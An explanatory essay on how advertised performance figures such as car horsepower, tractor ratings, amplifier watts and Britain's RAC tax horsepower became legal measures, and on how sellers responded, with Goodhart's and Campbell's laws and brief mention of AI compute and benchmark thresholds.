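# When sellers' performance figures became legal measures: horsepower, fuel economy, computer speed and AI

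## How an advertised number becomes a legal one

Sellers often describe a machine by a single number, such as horsepower for a car, watts for an amplifier or megabits per second for an internet connection. Governments have often based a tax, a licence or a subsidy on such a number, or on a formula that uses it. They now do the same with artificial intelligence, using the rated speed of chips, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and scores on standard tests. The older cases, which go back to 1910, show how far each number came to differ from the performance it described, and what sellers did once money or permission depended on it.

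Cadillac rated the 8.2-litre engine of its 1970 Eldorado at 400 horsepower and that of the 1972 model at 235. Most of the drop came from a change of test. Detroit had preferred to quote "gross" horsepower, the output of a bare engine on a test stand, until California passed a law requiring "net" horsepower, measured with the engine's ordinary exhaust and accessories in place. Carmakers then switched to net figures across the whole country. Cadillac rated the 1971 engine both ways, at 365 gross and 235 net. The real loss since 1970, which came from a lower compression ratio, was only about a tenth, according to *Understanding Gross Versus Net Horsepower Ratings*, an article on the car-history site Ate Up With Motor. A fixed discount would not have corrected the old figures, because the gap between gross and net varied from engine to engine. General Motors also rated a 7.4-litre Corvette engine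 at 365 gross horsepower in 1971, but that engine made 285 net, 50 more than the Cadillac's, according to the motoring news site Carscoops.

Horsepower in those brochures was a *sales figure*, a performance number that sellers use to win buyers. It became a *legal metric*, a number on which something depends under a law, rule, tax or public contract, when section 9950 of the California Vehicle Code required any advertisement that mentioned the horsepower of a 1972 or later car to state only the net rating. *Test conditions* are the fixed circumstances, such as load, temperature or driving pattern, under which a figure is measured. The *Engine Rating Code* (1971) of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sets them for engines and lists what a manufacturer must do before calling a result "SAE net" or "SAE gross".

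A *proxy* is a measurable number that stands in for what a law is concerned with. Net horsepower is a close proxy for what a car buyer wants to know. An export official wants to know whether a foreign military could do something dangerous with a computer, and the computer's theoretical speed is a much more distant proxy for that.

### Six routes into law

- Lawmakers may fix how sellers state a figure, as the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, did for amplifier watts in 1974.
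- They may use it as a tax base: Britain for decades charged car owners according to a horsepower formula.
- A fleet standard limits the average figure across all the vehicles a maker sells, as a US law of 1975 did for miles per gallon.
- A *threshold* is a value above or below which a legal duty, licence or presumption applies, and US exporters have needed a licence to ship computers above a set theoretical speed to certain countries.
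- An eligibility test decides who gets public money: US broadband subsidies go to places where no provider offers a set speed.
- A purchasing specification puts the number into a public contract, as when European public bodies asked for computers with a minimum processor clock speed (the number of ticks per second that pace a chip).

The way a figure enters the law changes which figure the seller prefers. Sellers want a high figure for advertising, a low one if it is taxed, and one just below the threshold if the law sets one. An internet provider that does not want a subsidised competitor has a reason to report that it already serves an area well.

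Carmakers made the same reversal before any legislature stepped in. In the 1960s drag-racing officials sometimes sorted cars into classes by advertised horsepower, and insurers put surcharges on very powerful cars. Carmakers kept overstating the power of their ordinary engines but began understating that of their strongest. General Motors also had an internal limit of one gross horsepower per ten pounds of car for every model except the Corvette, so Pontiac rated its 3,300-pound Firebird at 325 horsepower and the heavier GTO, which had mostly the same engine, at 360.

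### How a figure departs from performance

The *real-world gap* is the difference between the official figure and performance in ordinary use, as a percentage of the official figure. If we take the net rating as performance in ordinary use, the 1971 Eldorado's gap was 36 per cent.

That gap came from flattering test conditions, not falsified results. An industry insider told the *New York Times* in December 1971 that the gross rating was like judging a soldier's stamina in shorts and tennis shoes, when the army cares how he performs with helmet, pack and rifle.

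A formula can also leave out something that matters. A reader of Ate Up With Motor had a 1969 Chevrolet Chevelle whose Missouri title listed it at 48 horsepower. The site's writer took this for a tax rating, which depends only on the number and width of the cylinders. Chevrolet had rated the engine at 200 gross horsepower, and the writer guessed that it made 130 to 140 once installed. If that guess is right, the figure on the government document was further off than Chevrolet's.

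Makers may tune the product to the test. A manufacturer who knows the exact speeds in a laboratory driving schedule can choose gear ratios that save fuel at those speeds, but drivers who go faster save less. Self-reported figures can also contain cruder errors when no outsider has to witness the measurement, as with the Firebird.

Finally, a legal formula can become inaccurate as technology changes, even if it was well designed and no one games it. Tax horsepower was reasonably close to real power in the early twentieth century, but later engines produced ten times their taxable rating or more.

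The table lists the main cases. Several have two or three of these faults, and the last column gives the one that did most to keep the number from serving its purpose.

| Figure | Date | Legal use | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax horsepower, Britain | 1910 formula | Annual car tax | Counted only the width and number of cylinders |
| Engine horsepower, California | 1970 law, for 1972 models | Rule on advertising | Earlier gross ratings came from bare engines |
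| Amplifier watts, US | 1974 | Rule on advertising | Sellers had chosen their own test conditions |
| Miles per gallon, US | 1975 law | Window label and fleet standard | Laboratory driving gentler than the road |
| Computer speed, US | Until 2006, in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) | Export licence threshold | Theoretical speed; ordinary machines caught up with the limit |
| Processor clock speed, Europe | Early 2000s | Purchasing specification | Chips differ in the work they do per tick |
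| Carbon dioxide per kilometre, EU | 2009 | Fleet standard | Makers tuned cars to the test |
| Vacuum cleaner energy use, EU | 2014, annulled 2018 | Energy label | Test used an empty dust container |
| Broadband speed, US | 2015, raised 2024 | Test of which areas count as served | Providers reported advertised speeds |
| AI chip rating, US | 2023 | Export licence threshold | Makers designed chips to fall under the line |
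| Training compute (total operations used to train a model), EU | 2024 | Threshold for extra duties on AI developers | Counts what goes in, not what the model can do |
| AI benchmark scores, EU | 2024 | Evidence for classifying a model | A model may have seen the questions in training |
| AI accuracy figures, EU | 2024 | Required in instructions for high-risk systems | Result depends on the test data chosen |
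| Camera megapixels | None | None | Counts dots, not picture quality |

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. His estimates there suggested that the amount of money in the economy moved predictably with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used them as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending in 1971, reasoning that it could steer the money supply through interest rates alone. Within a couple of years, broad money (cash plus most bank deposits) was growing far faster than the estimates had predicted.

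Goodhart argues in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that the reform itself had changed how banks behaved. Free to compete, they offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Such loans increased the official measure of money without financing any spending. Critics blamed lax policy instead, so the cause is disputed. Goodhart was struck that in most developed countries, the definition of money that broke down worst was nearly always the one the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

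Goodhart's joke for a 1975 conference in Sydney was that a regular pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when a government starts to use it as a means of control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives a simpler example. Sales of wedding rings predict weddings and, less reliably, births. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation was real, but it depended on nobody having a reason to disturb it.

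In an encyclopedia entry that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He also wrote that authorities want to show they have met the targets they set, and may hold back when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the results. Later users of the law tend to leave out this point.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which dealt with the auditing of British universities. It is stronger than Goodhart's "tend to", and probably too strong, since American carmakers still quote net horsepower half a century after California wrote it into law. But the California rule set only the method of measurement and did not require any particular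 horsepower. The law therefore added no reward for a high or low reading, and the pressure on the figure still came from buyers. Goodhart's warning applies with more force to a tax or a threshold, which does reward particular values.

Steele also compares the law with a related but more hopeful argument by the economist Robert Lucas, who held that past statistics cannot predict the effect of a new policy unless the analysis includes how people will react to it. A rule-writer can try to work out those reactions beforehand. US fuel-economy limits, for instance, vary with a vehicle's "footprint", the area between its wheels, so a maker can get an easier limit by building a bigger car. Observers had long suspected that this would make American cars bigger, and the journalist Ed Crooks reported that the economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee had produced the strongest evidence yet that they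 were right.

Bigger cars are a different kind of harm from an unreliable statistic, and a second principle, Campbell's law, covers them. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about evaluating social programmes, argued in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught disadvantaged children for fees that depended on gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and in a narrow sense they were right. But the score stopped measuring what the children had learned, and the children got worse teaching.

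Campbell called his evidence mainly anecdotal and noted that some numbers had remained reliable. Chicagoans trusted the census more than the vote count, although voting had far stricter safeguards. He thought they were right, because elections decided jobs and power while little had depended on the census. On this view, numbers become corrupted when much depends on them. In Texarkana an outside evaluator uncovered the cheating, which is one reason to care who runs the test behind a legal metric.

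### Why officials choose numbers anyway

Officials keep writing such fragile figures into law because of distrust, according to the historian Theodore Porter. His *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) traces the rise of cost-benefit analysis in the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 act let the Corps build a flood-control project only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked public competition, then attacked the Corps's calculations in Congress. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, had its own method, and the two agencies reached contradictory results over a dam on the Kings River in California. That fight lasted more than a decade. The solution was a uniform method that left each agency less room for judgment.

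Officials in this position want a number because it does not look like their own opinion. A sales figure suits them because it already exists and the public understands it. Porter's comparison with income tax also applies. Nobody would trust citizens to pay a fair share without rules, so the state writes rules, accountants stretch them, and the state writes more.

*In Numbers We Trust* (1997), Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's earlier book on the subject, contrasted open, quantitative and adversarial American regulation with a British style that relied on private understandings. The contrast has limits here, because it was Britain that taxed cars by formula, and a tax on engines needs a number whatever a country's regulatory style.

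In a 2007 study of American law schools, which a magazine ranks every year, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder used the word "reactivity" for the way people change their behaviour when someone measures them. Schools moved money towards whatever the ranking counted, and some hired their own unemployed graduates to raise their employment rate. The ranking also changed how deans and applicants thought, so that a school's rank became part of its identity. Horsepower ratings had a similar effect on cars, though Detroit's engineers went along willingly.

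Not every legal number began with sellers. Public engineers developed the Corps's benefit-cost ratio, and it was not used to advertise dams. Training compute began mainly as a figure that AI researchers tracked, and leading developers now mostly don't disclose it, whereas sellers advertised horsepower. Other numbers began in law and were then used in advertising. The miles-per-gallon figure in an American car advertisement comes from a federal test procedure, and the name of the Citroën 2CV, *deux chevaux* or "two horses", comes from the French car tax.

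## Engine power and amplifier watts: laws that fixed the test conditions

The mildest way to regulate a sales figure is to dictate how it is measured without setting a minimum. Nebraska did this for tractors in 1919, California for car engines in 1970 and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for amplifiers in 1974. In Nebraska, for example, a low-powered tractor was legal as long as its maker advertised its power accurately. The laws differed in who wrote and ran the tests, and Nebraska's went furthest because the state did both.

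### Nebraska's tractor tests

In 1916 Wilmot Crozier, a Nebraska farmer, bought a Ford tractor that had no connection to Henry Ford. A Minnesota company had named it after one of its own engineers, hoping to profit from the shared name, and Crozier was misled, according to History Nebraska's *Tractor Testing in Nebraska*. The tractor gave so much trouble that he demanded a replacement, which was no better. He replaced that with a second-hand Bull, but only his next tractor, a new Rumely OilPull, served him adequately. *The Nebraska Tractor Test Law, 1919-1927* (Gas Engine Magazine, 1970) reports that many farmers had similar experiences. Small, struggling companies were selling what were effectively experimental models and promising spare parts that never came. About 160 firms made tractors in the United States at the time, according to the magazine Farm Collector.

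The established manufacturers wanted a common test too. They had entered their tractors in public competitions, but the procedures varied so much that the results were inconclusive, and the organisers shared them only within the trade. In April 1919 the tractor makers in the industry's trade association voted unanimously to ask the US Department of Agriculture to test tractors and certify their power. The agriculture committee in Congress refused, saying that this was not a job for a federal agency.

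By then Nebraska had acted alone. Crozier had won a seat in the state legislature and written a bill with a state senator, Charles Warner, and a professor of agricultural engineering, L. W. Chase. The bill passed almost unanimously in March 1919. From that July nobody could sell a tractor in Nebraska without a permit, although a temporary one allowed sales until the test. For a full permit, the maker had to submit a tractor of each model to the University of Nebraska for testing. A board of engineers compared the results with the maker's published claims, and the state refused the permit if the results did not support them. The maker also had to keep a stock of spare parts in the state.

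Tractor makers usually advertised two numbers. Drawbar horsepower is the power with which a tractor pulls a plough or wagon, and belt horsepower is the power it delivers through a flat belt to a threshing machine or saw. A maker that called its tractor a "12-25" was claiming 12 drawbar and 25 belt horsepower. The board first planned to test pulling power by ploughing, but realised that it might have to plough up the campus and the land around it. Instead it laid a half-mile cinder track and built a load car, which the tractor dragged while instruments measured the pull.

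Each tractor first worked for twelve hours at between a third of its load and full load, to loosen up. It then drove an electric dynamometer, a machine that resists the engine and measures the power reaching it. This test ran for two hours at the power the maker had advertised, then at varying loads, and finally for an hour at maximum power. On the track, the tractor pulled the load car for ten hours at its advertised rating, so an engine that could reach its rated power only for a moment would have failed. Short runs followed against an increasing load until the wheels slipped too much.

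Testing began in autumn 1919 with a Twin City 12-20, but snow interrupted the work and the maker later withdrew the tractor. A Waterloo Boy 12-25 became the first to finish, on 9 April 1920. By late October the university had completed 65 tests, three more makers had pulled out after preliminary runs, and another 35 had withdrawn their applications before sending a tractor. About 37% of the tractors entered therefore never finished. Some makers may have had other reasons to pull out, such as a model going out of production, but fear of the result very likely played a part.

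Gas Engine Magazine reports several reasons for the overstatements that the tests exposed. Some makers quoted the corrected power of a bare engine, although a farmer can use only the power that reaches the drawbar or belt. Some calculated a theoretical pull by assuming peak engine power and no wheel slip. Others did not know how powerful their tractors were and had copied a figure from the company that supplied the parts, so a rule against lying would not have caught them.

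Tractors improved quickly once testing began. Those the university tested in 1920 averaged 7.56 horsepower-hours per gallon of fuel, and those tested in 1927 averaged 9.80. Over the same years, average weight per horsepower fell from 356 pounds to 233. The law may have sped up these improvements, because the tests' fuel consumption figures were published, but engines were getting better anyway.

Tractor makers were hostile at first. A group met in Lincoln, the state capital, in June 1919, and a small minority wanted to fight the law in court. The makers mainly feared that other legislatures full of farmers would pass their own laws, each perhaps with a different test. That did not happen, because one test proved to be enough. The Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory (2020) writes in its history that a tractor without a successful Nebraska test became hard to sell even in states where the law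 did not apply. It also credits the law with driving out disreputable manufacturers, though it adds that the Depression closed many firms as well.

Farmers suggested in the late 1960s that the laboratory measure tractor noise, and it began to do so in 1971. Although no legal limit applied, manufacturers started competing to build quieter tractors as soon as the results appeared in the laboratory's reports.

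Until 1986, a tractor could qualify only at Nebraska's laboratory. That year, after makers complained about paying for two sets of tests, the state agreed to accept results from foreign test stations that followed the code of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The code was essentially the same as Nebraska's own procedure.

### Gross and net horsepower

Detroit carmakers still normally quoted the power of a bare engine half a century after the Nebraska tests exposed the practice in 1920. To measure this gross power, testers run the engine alone on a stand, without the parts it would otherwise have to drive, such as the water pump, cooling fan and alternator. They leave off the air cleaner, which restricts the air going in, and replace the silenced exhaust with free-flowing pipes. They set the ignition timing and fuel mixture for maximum power, whereas a car on sale needs settings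 that also keep it quiet, easy to start and within emission limits. Finally, they adjust the reading to a standard air pressure and temperature.

A net test puts back the engine's ordinary exhaust, air cleaner, fan and accessories. It uses the timing the customer gets and intake air warmed as it would be under a bonnet. The engine is still on a stand, and both tests measure power at the flywheel, where it leaves the engine, so neither counts the power lost in the gearbox and axle on the way to the wheels.

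The next table lists some engines for which makers published both gross and net ratings. The last column gives the difference as a percentage of the gross rating. For the Mustang, the table compares the 1971 gross rating with the 1972 net rating of an engine that Ford appears to have left unchanged.

| Engine | Gross hp | Net hp | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet 3.5-litre six, 1950 | 92 | 85 | 8% | Ate Up With Motor |
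| Chevrolet 4.3-litre V8, 1955 | 162 | 137 | 15% | Ate Up With Motor |
| Triumph TR4, early 1960s | 105 | 100 | 5% | Ate Up With Motor |
| Corvette 5.7-litre V8, base version, 1971 | 270 | 210 | 22% | Carscoops |
| Corvette 5.7-litre V8, LT1 version, 1971 | 330 | 275 | 17% | Carscoops |
| Dodge Charger 5.2-litre V8, 1971 | 230 | 155 | 33% | Carscoops |
| Chrysler 7-litre Hemi V8, 1971 | 425 | 350 | 18% | Carscoops |
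| Ford Mustang 4.1-litre six, 1971–72 | 145 | 95 | 34% | Carscoops |

The gap between gross and net ratings was modest in 1950 and grew as carmakers found that big numbers sold cars. It was usually small for foreign makers, who manipulated the gross test less. Carscoops writes that basic four- and six-cylinder engines were not hugely affected by the change, but the Mustang six in its own list lost more than a third of its rating, almost as much as the Cadillac Eldorado. Gross ratings also did not always rank engines correctly. The LT1 Corvette's gross rating was 35 horsepower below the Eldorado's, but its net rating was 40 higher.

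For the most powerful engines, the gross figure could be too low, because drag-racing classes, insurers and company politics gave carmakers reasons to understate power. Chevrolet's 6.5-litre Corvette engine of 1965 was rated at 425 horsepower. The 1966 version grew to 7 litres, and some early publicity listed it at 450. Chevrolet hastily cut this to 425, the same as the smaller engine, to the disbelief of reviewers. It also lowered the engine speed at which it quoted the power, from 6,400 revolutions a minute to 5,600. An engine that peaks at the higher speed makes less power at the lower one, so the new figure may have been accurate at 5,600 and still misleading about the engine's maximum power.

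People in the business did not take such numbers at face value. Pontiac executives admitted to the magazine *Car Life* in 1969 that the 370 horsepower they quoted for their strongest GTO was a political fiction. Drag-racing officials soon learned to ignore advertised figures and class cars by how they actually performed, but ordinary buyers and insurers' clerks had no such way to correct the numbers.

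Section 9950 of the California Vehicle Code, which the legislature passed in 1970, covers brochures, owner's manuals and sales manuals as well as advertisements. It exempts diesels and any vehicle with a gross weight rating (the maximum loaded weight the maker allows) of 6,000 pounds or more. The law allows only the net horsepower figure. If it had merely required that figure, dealers could have printed it in small type under the gross one. Some carmakers in effect did this in 1971, when they published both figures and mostly promoted the larger.

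The California legislature defined net horsepower by standards of the engineers' society, the SAE, whose members include the carmakers' own engineers, instead of writing its own test. The 1970 bill referred to a standard called J245, and the text in the 2012 code, last amended in 1986, refers to a later one, J1349. Relying on the SAE saved California from having to run a laboratory like Nebraska's, but whenever the engineers replaced a standard, the statute was out of date until lawmakers amended it.

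Carmakers had practical reasons to use net figures outside California too. Two sets of brochures would have been awkward, and American customers can sue a company whose product falls short of its advertising. Ate Up With Motor suggests two less admirable motives. The switch let Detroit tell its critics that the horsepower race was over while giving up almost nothing. It also hid the real losses from lower compression and emission controls, since a Cadillac salesman could blame the whole drop on the new test. People still compare a 1969 gross rating with a 1975 net one and conclude that regulation wrecked the engines.

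Carmakers still tested their own engines after the test conditions were fixed. For more than thirty years, the wording of the standard for net ratings allowed more than one reading, and a company could choose a convenient one because no outsider had to check the result. In 2005 the SAE issued a further standard, J2723, which tightened the method and required a qualified independent observer to be present during the test. A maker that follows it may call the result "SAE Certified Power". Under the new standard, some engines' ratings fell and a few rose, though in most cases the makers had not significantly altered the engines. The increases suggest that not all of the earlier error was exaggeration.

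When the 2012 code appeared, California's law named only the measuring standard and still did not require a witness. Most carmakers, perhaps all, have adopted certification anyway for the cars they sell in America. A maker whose rivals all advertise certified figures has a reason to do the same, much as tractor makers had outside Nebraska.

### The Amplifier Rule

An amplifier takes a weak electrical signal from a record player, radio or phone and makes it strong enough to drive loudspeakers. Makers state its power in watts, and before 1974 they could honestly give the same amplifier several different wattages. Audio companies had been failing to agree on a standard since the mid-1950s, and many quoted "music power", a generous rating. To get a realistic figure, buyers had to subtract 10 to 25 per cent and then halve the result, so 100 advertised watts meant about 38 to 45, according to the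 FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024).

Three test conditions account for most of the variation. The first is the load, which is the loudspeaker's resistance to current, or impedance, measured in ohms. Power equals the square of the voltage divided by the resistance, so an amplifier that held its voltage steady would deliver twice as many watts each time the ohms halved. Real amplifiers deliver less than that because they can supply only so much current. In the FTC's example, an amplifier gives 215 watts into 8 ohms, 350 into 4 and 550 into 2, so a seller can multiply the figure by about two and a half by rating the same amplifier at 2 ohms instead of 8.

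Frequency range matters because low and high notes are harder to amplify than middle ones. A cheap amplifier may produce its full power at 1,000 hertz, about the pitch of a trumpet, and much less at the pitch of a kettledrum or a piccolo. The Commission wrote in 1974 that measuring power only at 1,000 hertz was "inherently deceptive", because a buyer expects the stated power across the whole range of sound.

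An amplifier's measured power also rises with the distortion the tester accepts. As it approaches its limit, an amplifier adds overtones that were not in the original music. Engineers express the strength of these overtones as a percentage of the signal, called total harmonic distortion. The FTC had evidence of an amplifier that produced 20 watts at 0.5 per cent distortion and 30 watts at 5 per cent.

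The 1974 rule dealt with some of the cruder tricks. Testers had to work in still air at 25 degrees Celsius or warmer, so that they could not use artificial cooling to reach a power that would overheat the amplifier in a living room. They had to run an amplifier made for the mains from the mains, because a battery would have removed the hum that a household hears. The rating had to be for continuous power.

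But the rule left sellers some control over the three conditions that mattered most. They could choose the frequency range and distortion limit, and they could replace the default load of 8 ohms if the amplifier was designed mainly for another load. In return, they had to disclose the values they chose. In 1998 the Commission concluded that too few consumers understood these disclosures, and in 2000 it stopped requiring them in media advertising, though it still required them in brochures and specification sheets. As a result, many buyers could no longer see which conditions a seller had chosen.

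By 2021 some sellers were advertising an Onkyo stereo receiver at 45 watts per channel and others were advertising the same model at 100, according to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2023). Staff found dozens of such cases and traced them to different test settings. Even where sellers did state the conditions, comparison was hopeless. Three amplifiers on sale in March 2023 illustrate this:

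| Amplifier | Advertised watts | Load | Frequency | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denon PMA-600NE | 70 | 4 ohms | 1,000 Hz only | 0.7% |
| Russound P75 | 60 | 8 ohms | 1,000 Hz only | 1% |
| Onkyo A-9110 | 50 | 4 ohms | 20–20,000 Hz | 0.9% |

The Denon has the highest wattage figure, but the Russound is probably more powerful because its 60 watts went into the harder load. The Onkyo's 50 watts covered the whole range of hearing, and nobody could tell from the advertisement what it would deliver at 1,000 hertz. The FTC decided that disclosing the test conditions could not solve the problem because the average buyer will not do this sort of arithmetic. All but one of the roughly 550 people and companies who commented on the rule wanted to keep it, and many asked the FTC to standardize the three values.

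In 2022 the Commission proposed testing amplifiers at 8 ohms, from 20 to 20,000 hertz, with distortion below 0.1 per cent, a level that listeners cannot hear. Two commenters objected to the distortion limit. One, Dennis Murphy of the loudspeaker company Philharmonic Audio, pointed out that no valve amplifier reviewed in the magazine *Stereophile* over ten years could have met it. Valve amplifiers distort more by design, and many of their owners like the sound. Under the proposed limit, their makers would have had no lawful wattage to advertise. The Commission raised the limit to 1 per cent and made it cover noise such as mains hum as well as overtones. As a result, testers can now push a very clean amplifier to 1 per cent and measure some extra watts.

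The final rule took effect on 12 August 2024. Any seller who makes a claim about an amplifier's power must prominently give the figure from the standard test, labelled "FTC Power Output Rating". After five minutes at full power, the amplifier must meet the standard at every level from a quarter of a watt up to the rating. Sellers may add other ratings, but only in smaller type and next to the words "This rating was not tested under the FTC standard". The Commission had first proposed the wording "does not meet" the standard, but softened it after the industry complained that this disparaged respectable international methods.

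Home-cinema receivers feed five, seven or more loudspeakers. The rule had always required testers to drive all "associated channels" at once, but it did not say which channels those were. In 2010 the Commission issued guidance that they included at least the front left and front right, and the 2024 amendments wrote this into the rule. Commenters had suggested other schemes, such as driving five channels at 70 per cent, but none supplied evidence of how people use these receivers at home. So a seven-channel receiver's official rating may come from a test that drove only two channels. Because the channels typically share one power supply, the receiver probably cannot deliver the rated power to all seven at once.

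The main opponent of the amendments was the Consumer Technology Association, the trade body for American electronics companies. It had told the FTC that fixed conditions were unnecessary for separate amplifiers because manufacturers generally used them already. Within weeks of the final rule, it warned of tremendous costs if the rule applied to existing products. Its *Petition for Rule Clarification or, in the Alternative, Amendment* asked the FTC to cover only products designed, tested and made on or after 12 August 2024, and to suspend enforcement in the meantime. FTC staff had told the association that the rule did not exempt goods already on the shelves. The association replied that companies would have to retest old models, pull hundreds of thousands of units from the supply chain and reprint their boxes, and that new packaging alone takes four to six months to reach shops.

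Its better argument concerned soundbars and other devices that combine an amplifier and a loudspeaker. If the built-in speaker is not 8 ohms, an 8-ohm test gives a power level that the device can never reach in use. The Commission answered in the 2024 notice that a company that disliked the test need not advertise watts at all. This is consistent with the rule's purpose, but it means that fixing the test conditions can lead sellers to stop publishing a figure without replacing it with a better one.

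The FTC's *Petition for Rulemaking of Consumer Technology Association* (2024) opened the request to public comment that October. The following year the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, argued in *CEI Comments on Reducing Anti-Competitive Regulatory Barriers* that uniform testing burdened small specialist makers most. In September 2025 the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, included the Amplifier Rule in a list of regulations that might hinder competition, which he sent to the White House budget office. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) describes two possible exemptions, one for products from before August 2024 and one for certain integrated devices such as soundbars. The agency accepts there that the standard test works well for separate amplifiers but badly for devices with built-in ones.

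The budget office was still reviewing the report when the Commission published that statement, and the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 lists the Amplifier Rule among its current rulemakings. The 2024 wording was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Required disclosures* in February 2026. Oddly, the soundbar exemption would exclude some of the largest power claims in the market from the rule. In 2023, FTC staff easily found integrated systems advertised at 1,000 and 1,200 watts.

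### Acceleration and loudness

The Commission recognized in 1974 that uniform test conditions are useful only if they resemble normal use. The soundbar dispute arose because a single test cannot resemble the normal use of every product. Even when a fair test makes the figures for engines or amplifiers comparable, those figures describe only one component of the machine the buyer uses.

A car's acceleration depends on its weight, gearing and tyres as well as its engine. An honest net test would have given Pontiac's Firebird and GTO roughly equal figures, because their engines were nearly identical. But the Firebird was 300 pounds lighter, so it had about 9 per cent more power for each pound, which a buyer could not have learned from any engine rating. Nebraska's drawbar test came closer to what the state's farmers needed because it loaded the entire tractor, wheel slip included, though tractors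 pull better on a cinder track than in a wet field.

With amplifiers the distance is greater, because perceived loudness does not rise in proportion to watts. Engineers measure loudness in decibels, and the difference between two power levels is ten times the logarithm of their ratio. The two advertised figures for the Onkyo receiver, 45 and 100 watts, are about 3.5 decibels apart. Most listeners need an increase of around 10 decibels for music to seem twice as loud, which takes ten times the power. Loudspeakers also differ in how much sound they make from each watt, and one that is 3 decibels more efficient adds as much loudness as doubling the amplifier's rating. A maker of separate amplifiers cannot know which speakers the customer will connect, but a soundbar has its speakers built in, so its maker could publish how loud it plays.

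## Horsepower as a tax base in Britain

From 1910 until the late 1940s, British car owners paid a yearly tax based on horsepower, which the government calculated from a formula instead of measuring. Unlike the rules in California and Nebraska, the tax made customers pay more for a higher rating, so makers had a reason to design engines with a low one. Similarly, chipmakers later designed products to fit under American export limits.

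### The Royal Automobile Club formula

The Royal Automobile Club (RAC), the main organisation of British motorists, devised the formula in 1906:

horsepower = D² × N ÷ 2.5

D is the bore, the diameter of each cylinder in inches, and N is the number of cylinders. Hodgson shows in *The RAC HP (horsepower) Rating* that the formula follows from ordinary engineering and three assumptions. Many people have thought it arbitrary because it omits the stroke, the distance the piston travels up or down the cylinder.

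The first assumption was that burning fuel pushes on the piston with an average pressure of 90 pounds per square inch. Multiplying this by the piston's area, 0.785D², gives the force. The second was that the piston travels 1,000 feet a minute. In a four-stroke engine the fuel drives only one stroke in four, so the force acts over 250 of those feet. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute, so each cylinder produces 90 × 0.785D² × 250 ÷ 33,000, or about 0.535D² horsepower. The third assumption was that friction and other losses use up a quarter of this, which leaves 0.4D², or D² divided by 2.5.

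The stroke does not appear in the formula because the piston speed is fixed at 1,000 feet a minute. An engine with a longer stroke must then turn more slowly, and the smaller number of power strokes cancels out their greater length. Engineers at the time considered that speed the fastest a piston could move without excessive wear.

### From club rating to tax to model name

The club asked manufacturers to use the rating in their catalogues so that buyers could compare cars, according to Anders Clausager, a former archivist of British car companies, in *Automotive History Review* (2015). Sir Peter Bennett, an MP who supplied parts to the industry, instead told the Commons that the rating began as a way of handicapping racing cars (Hansard, 1947). Clausager relies on trade circulars from 1924, which are much closer to the events than Bennett's speech.

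The rating formula came before the tax. The MP H. A. Watt asked ministers about the formula by name in September 1909, although some accounts date it to 1910 and say that the government asked for it.

Earlier that year David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), had proposed taxing private cars by power instead of weight. He conceded that power was harder to establish than weight but thought it the fairer basis, according to Hansard's *New Taxation Motor Cars*. He expected the yield to rise from about £150,000 a year to £410,000. Watt asked whether officials would use the makers' own figures or the RAC's. The Treasury minister, Charles Hobhouse, replied that they would use the power a car could actually develop, "not upon any purely nominal rating", according to Hansard (1909). The law left the method to Treasury regulations, and the Treasury adopted the RAC formula.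 Clausager suggests that motorists could hardly object to a formula from their own club.

The Irish Statute Book's *Finance (1909-10) Act, 1910* (1910) lists eight tax bands for cars, from £2 2s (two pounds and two shillings, with 20 shillings to the pound) for up to 6½ horsepower to £42 for more than 60. In January 1921 a simpler and heavier tax replaced them, at £1 for each horsepower or part of one, with a minimum of £6.

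During the debate on that change, Sir Richard Cooper, an MP, pointed out that the transport minister, Sir Eric Geddes, could double the tax simply by rewriting the formula. Geddes agreed that his powers were unlimited, but said he would deplore any change for a considerable time because it would upset the whole manufacturing industry (Hansard, 1920). After ten years, makers had designed so many engines around the formula that correcting it would have hurt them. Parliament later changed the rate, to 15s per horsepower in 1935 and 25s in 1940, but kept the formula.

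Carmakers then used the tax rating to sell cars. Most British cars of the 1920s and 1930s were named after their ratings, such as the Morris Eight, Standard Nine and Ford Ten, and there was some snobbery about owning a Twelve instead of a Ten. The Austin Seven had a tax rating of eight, and Austin also gave its other models names one below their ratings, because a low number now suggested a car that was cheap to run. Some makers gave two figures, so that "16/65" meant a tax rating of 16 and a measured output of 65 horsepower.

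### The Model T and the Austin Seven

Ford built the Model T in Manchester from 1911. Its four cylinders had a bore of 3.75 inches, which gave it a rating of 22.5 horsepower (3.75² × 4 ÷ 2.5). The owner paid £6 6s a year under the 1910 bands and £23 from 1921. For a car just under 12 horsepower, the tax rose from £3 3s to £12. The difference in yearly tax between the two cars therefore grew from about £3 to £11.

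Austin launched the Seven in 1922, with a 2.2-inch bore that gave it a rating of 7.7 horsepower and a tax of £8. By 1924 its engine produced about 10.5 measured horsepower, while the Model T's produced about 20. The Ford owner was paying 23s in tax for each measured horsepower and the Austin owner about 15s. The formula slightly overstated the power of the Ford, a slow-turning 1908 design, and understated that of the newer Austin by more than a quarter.

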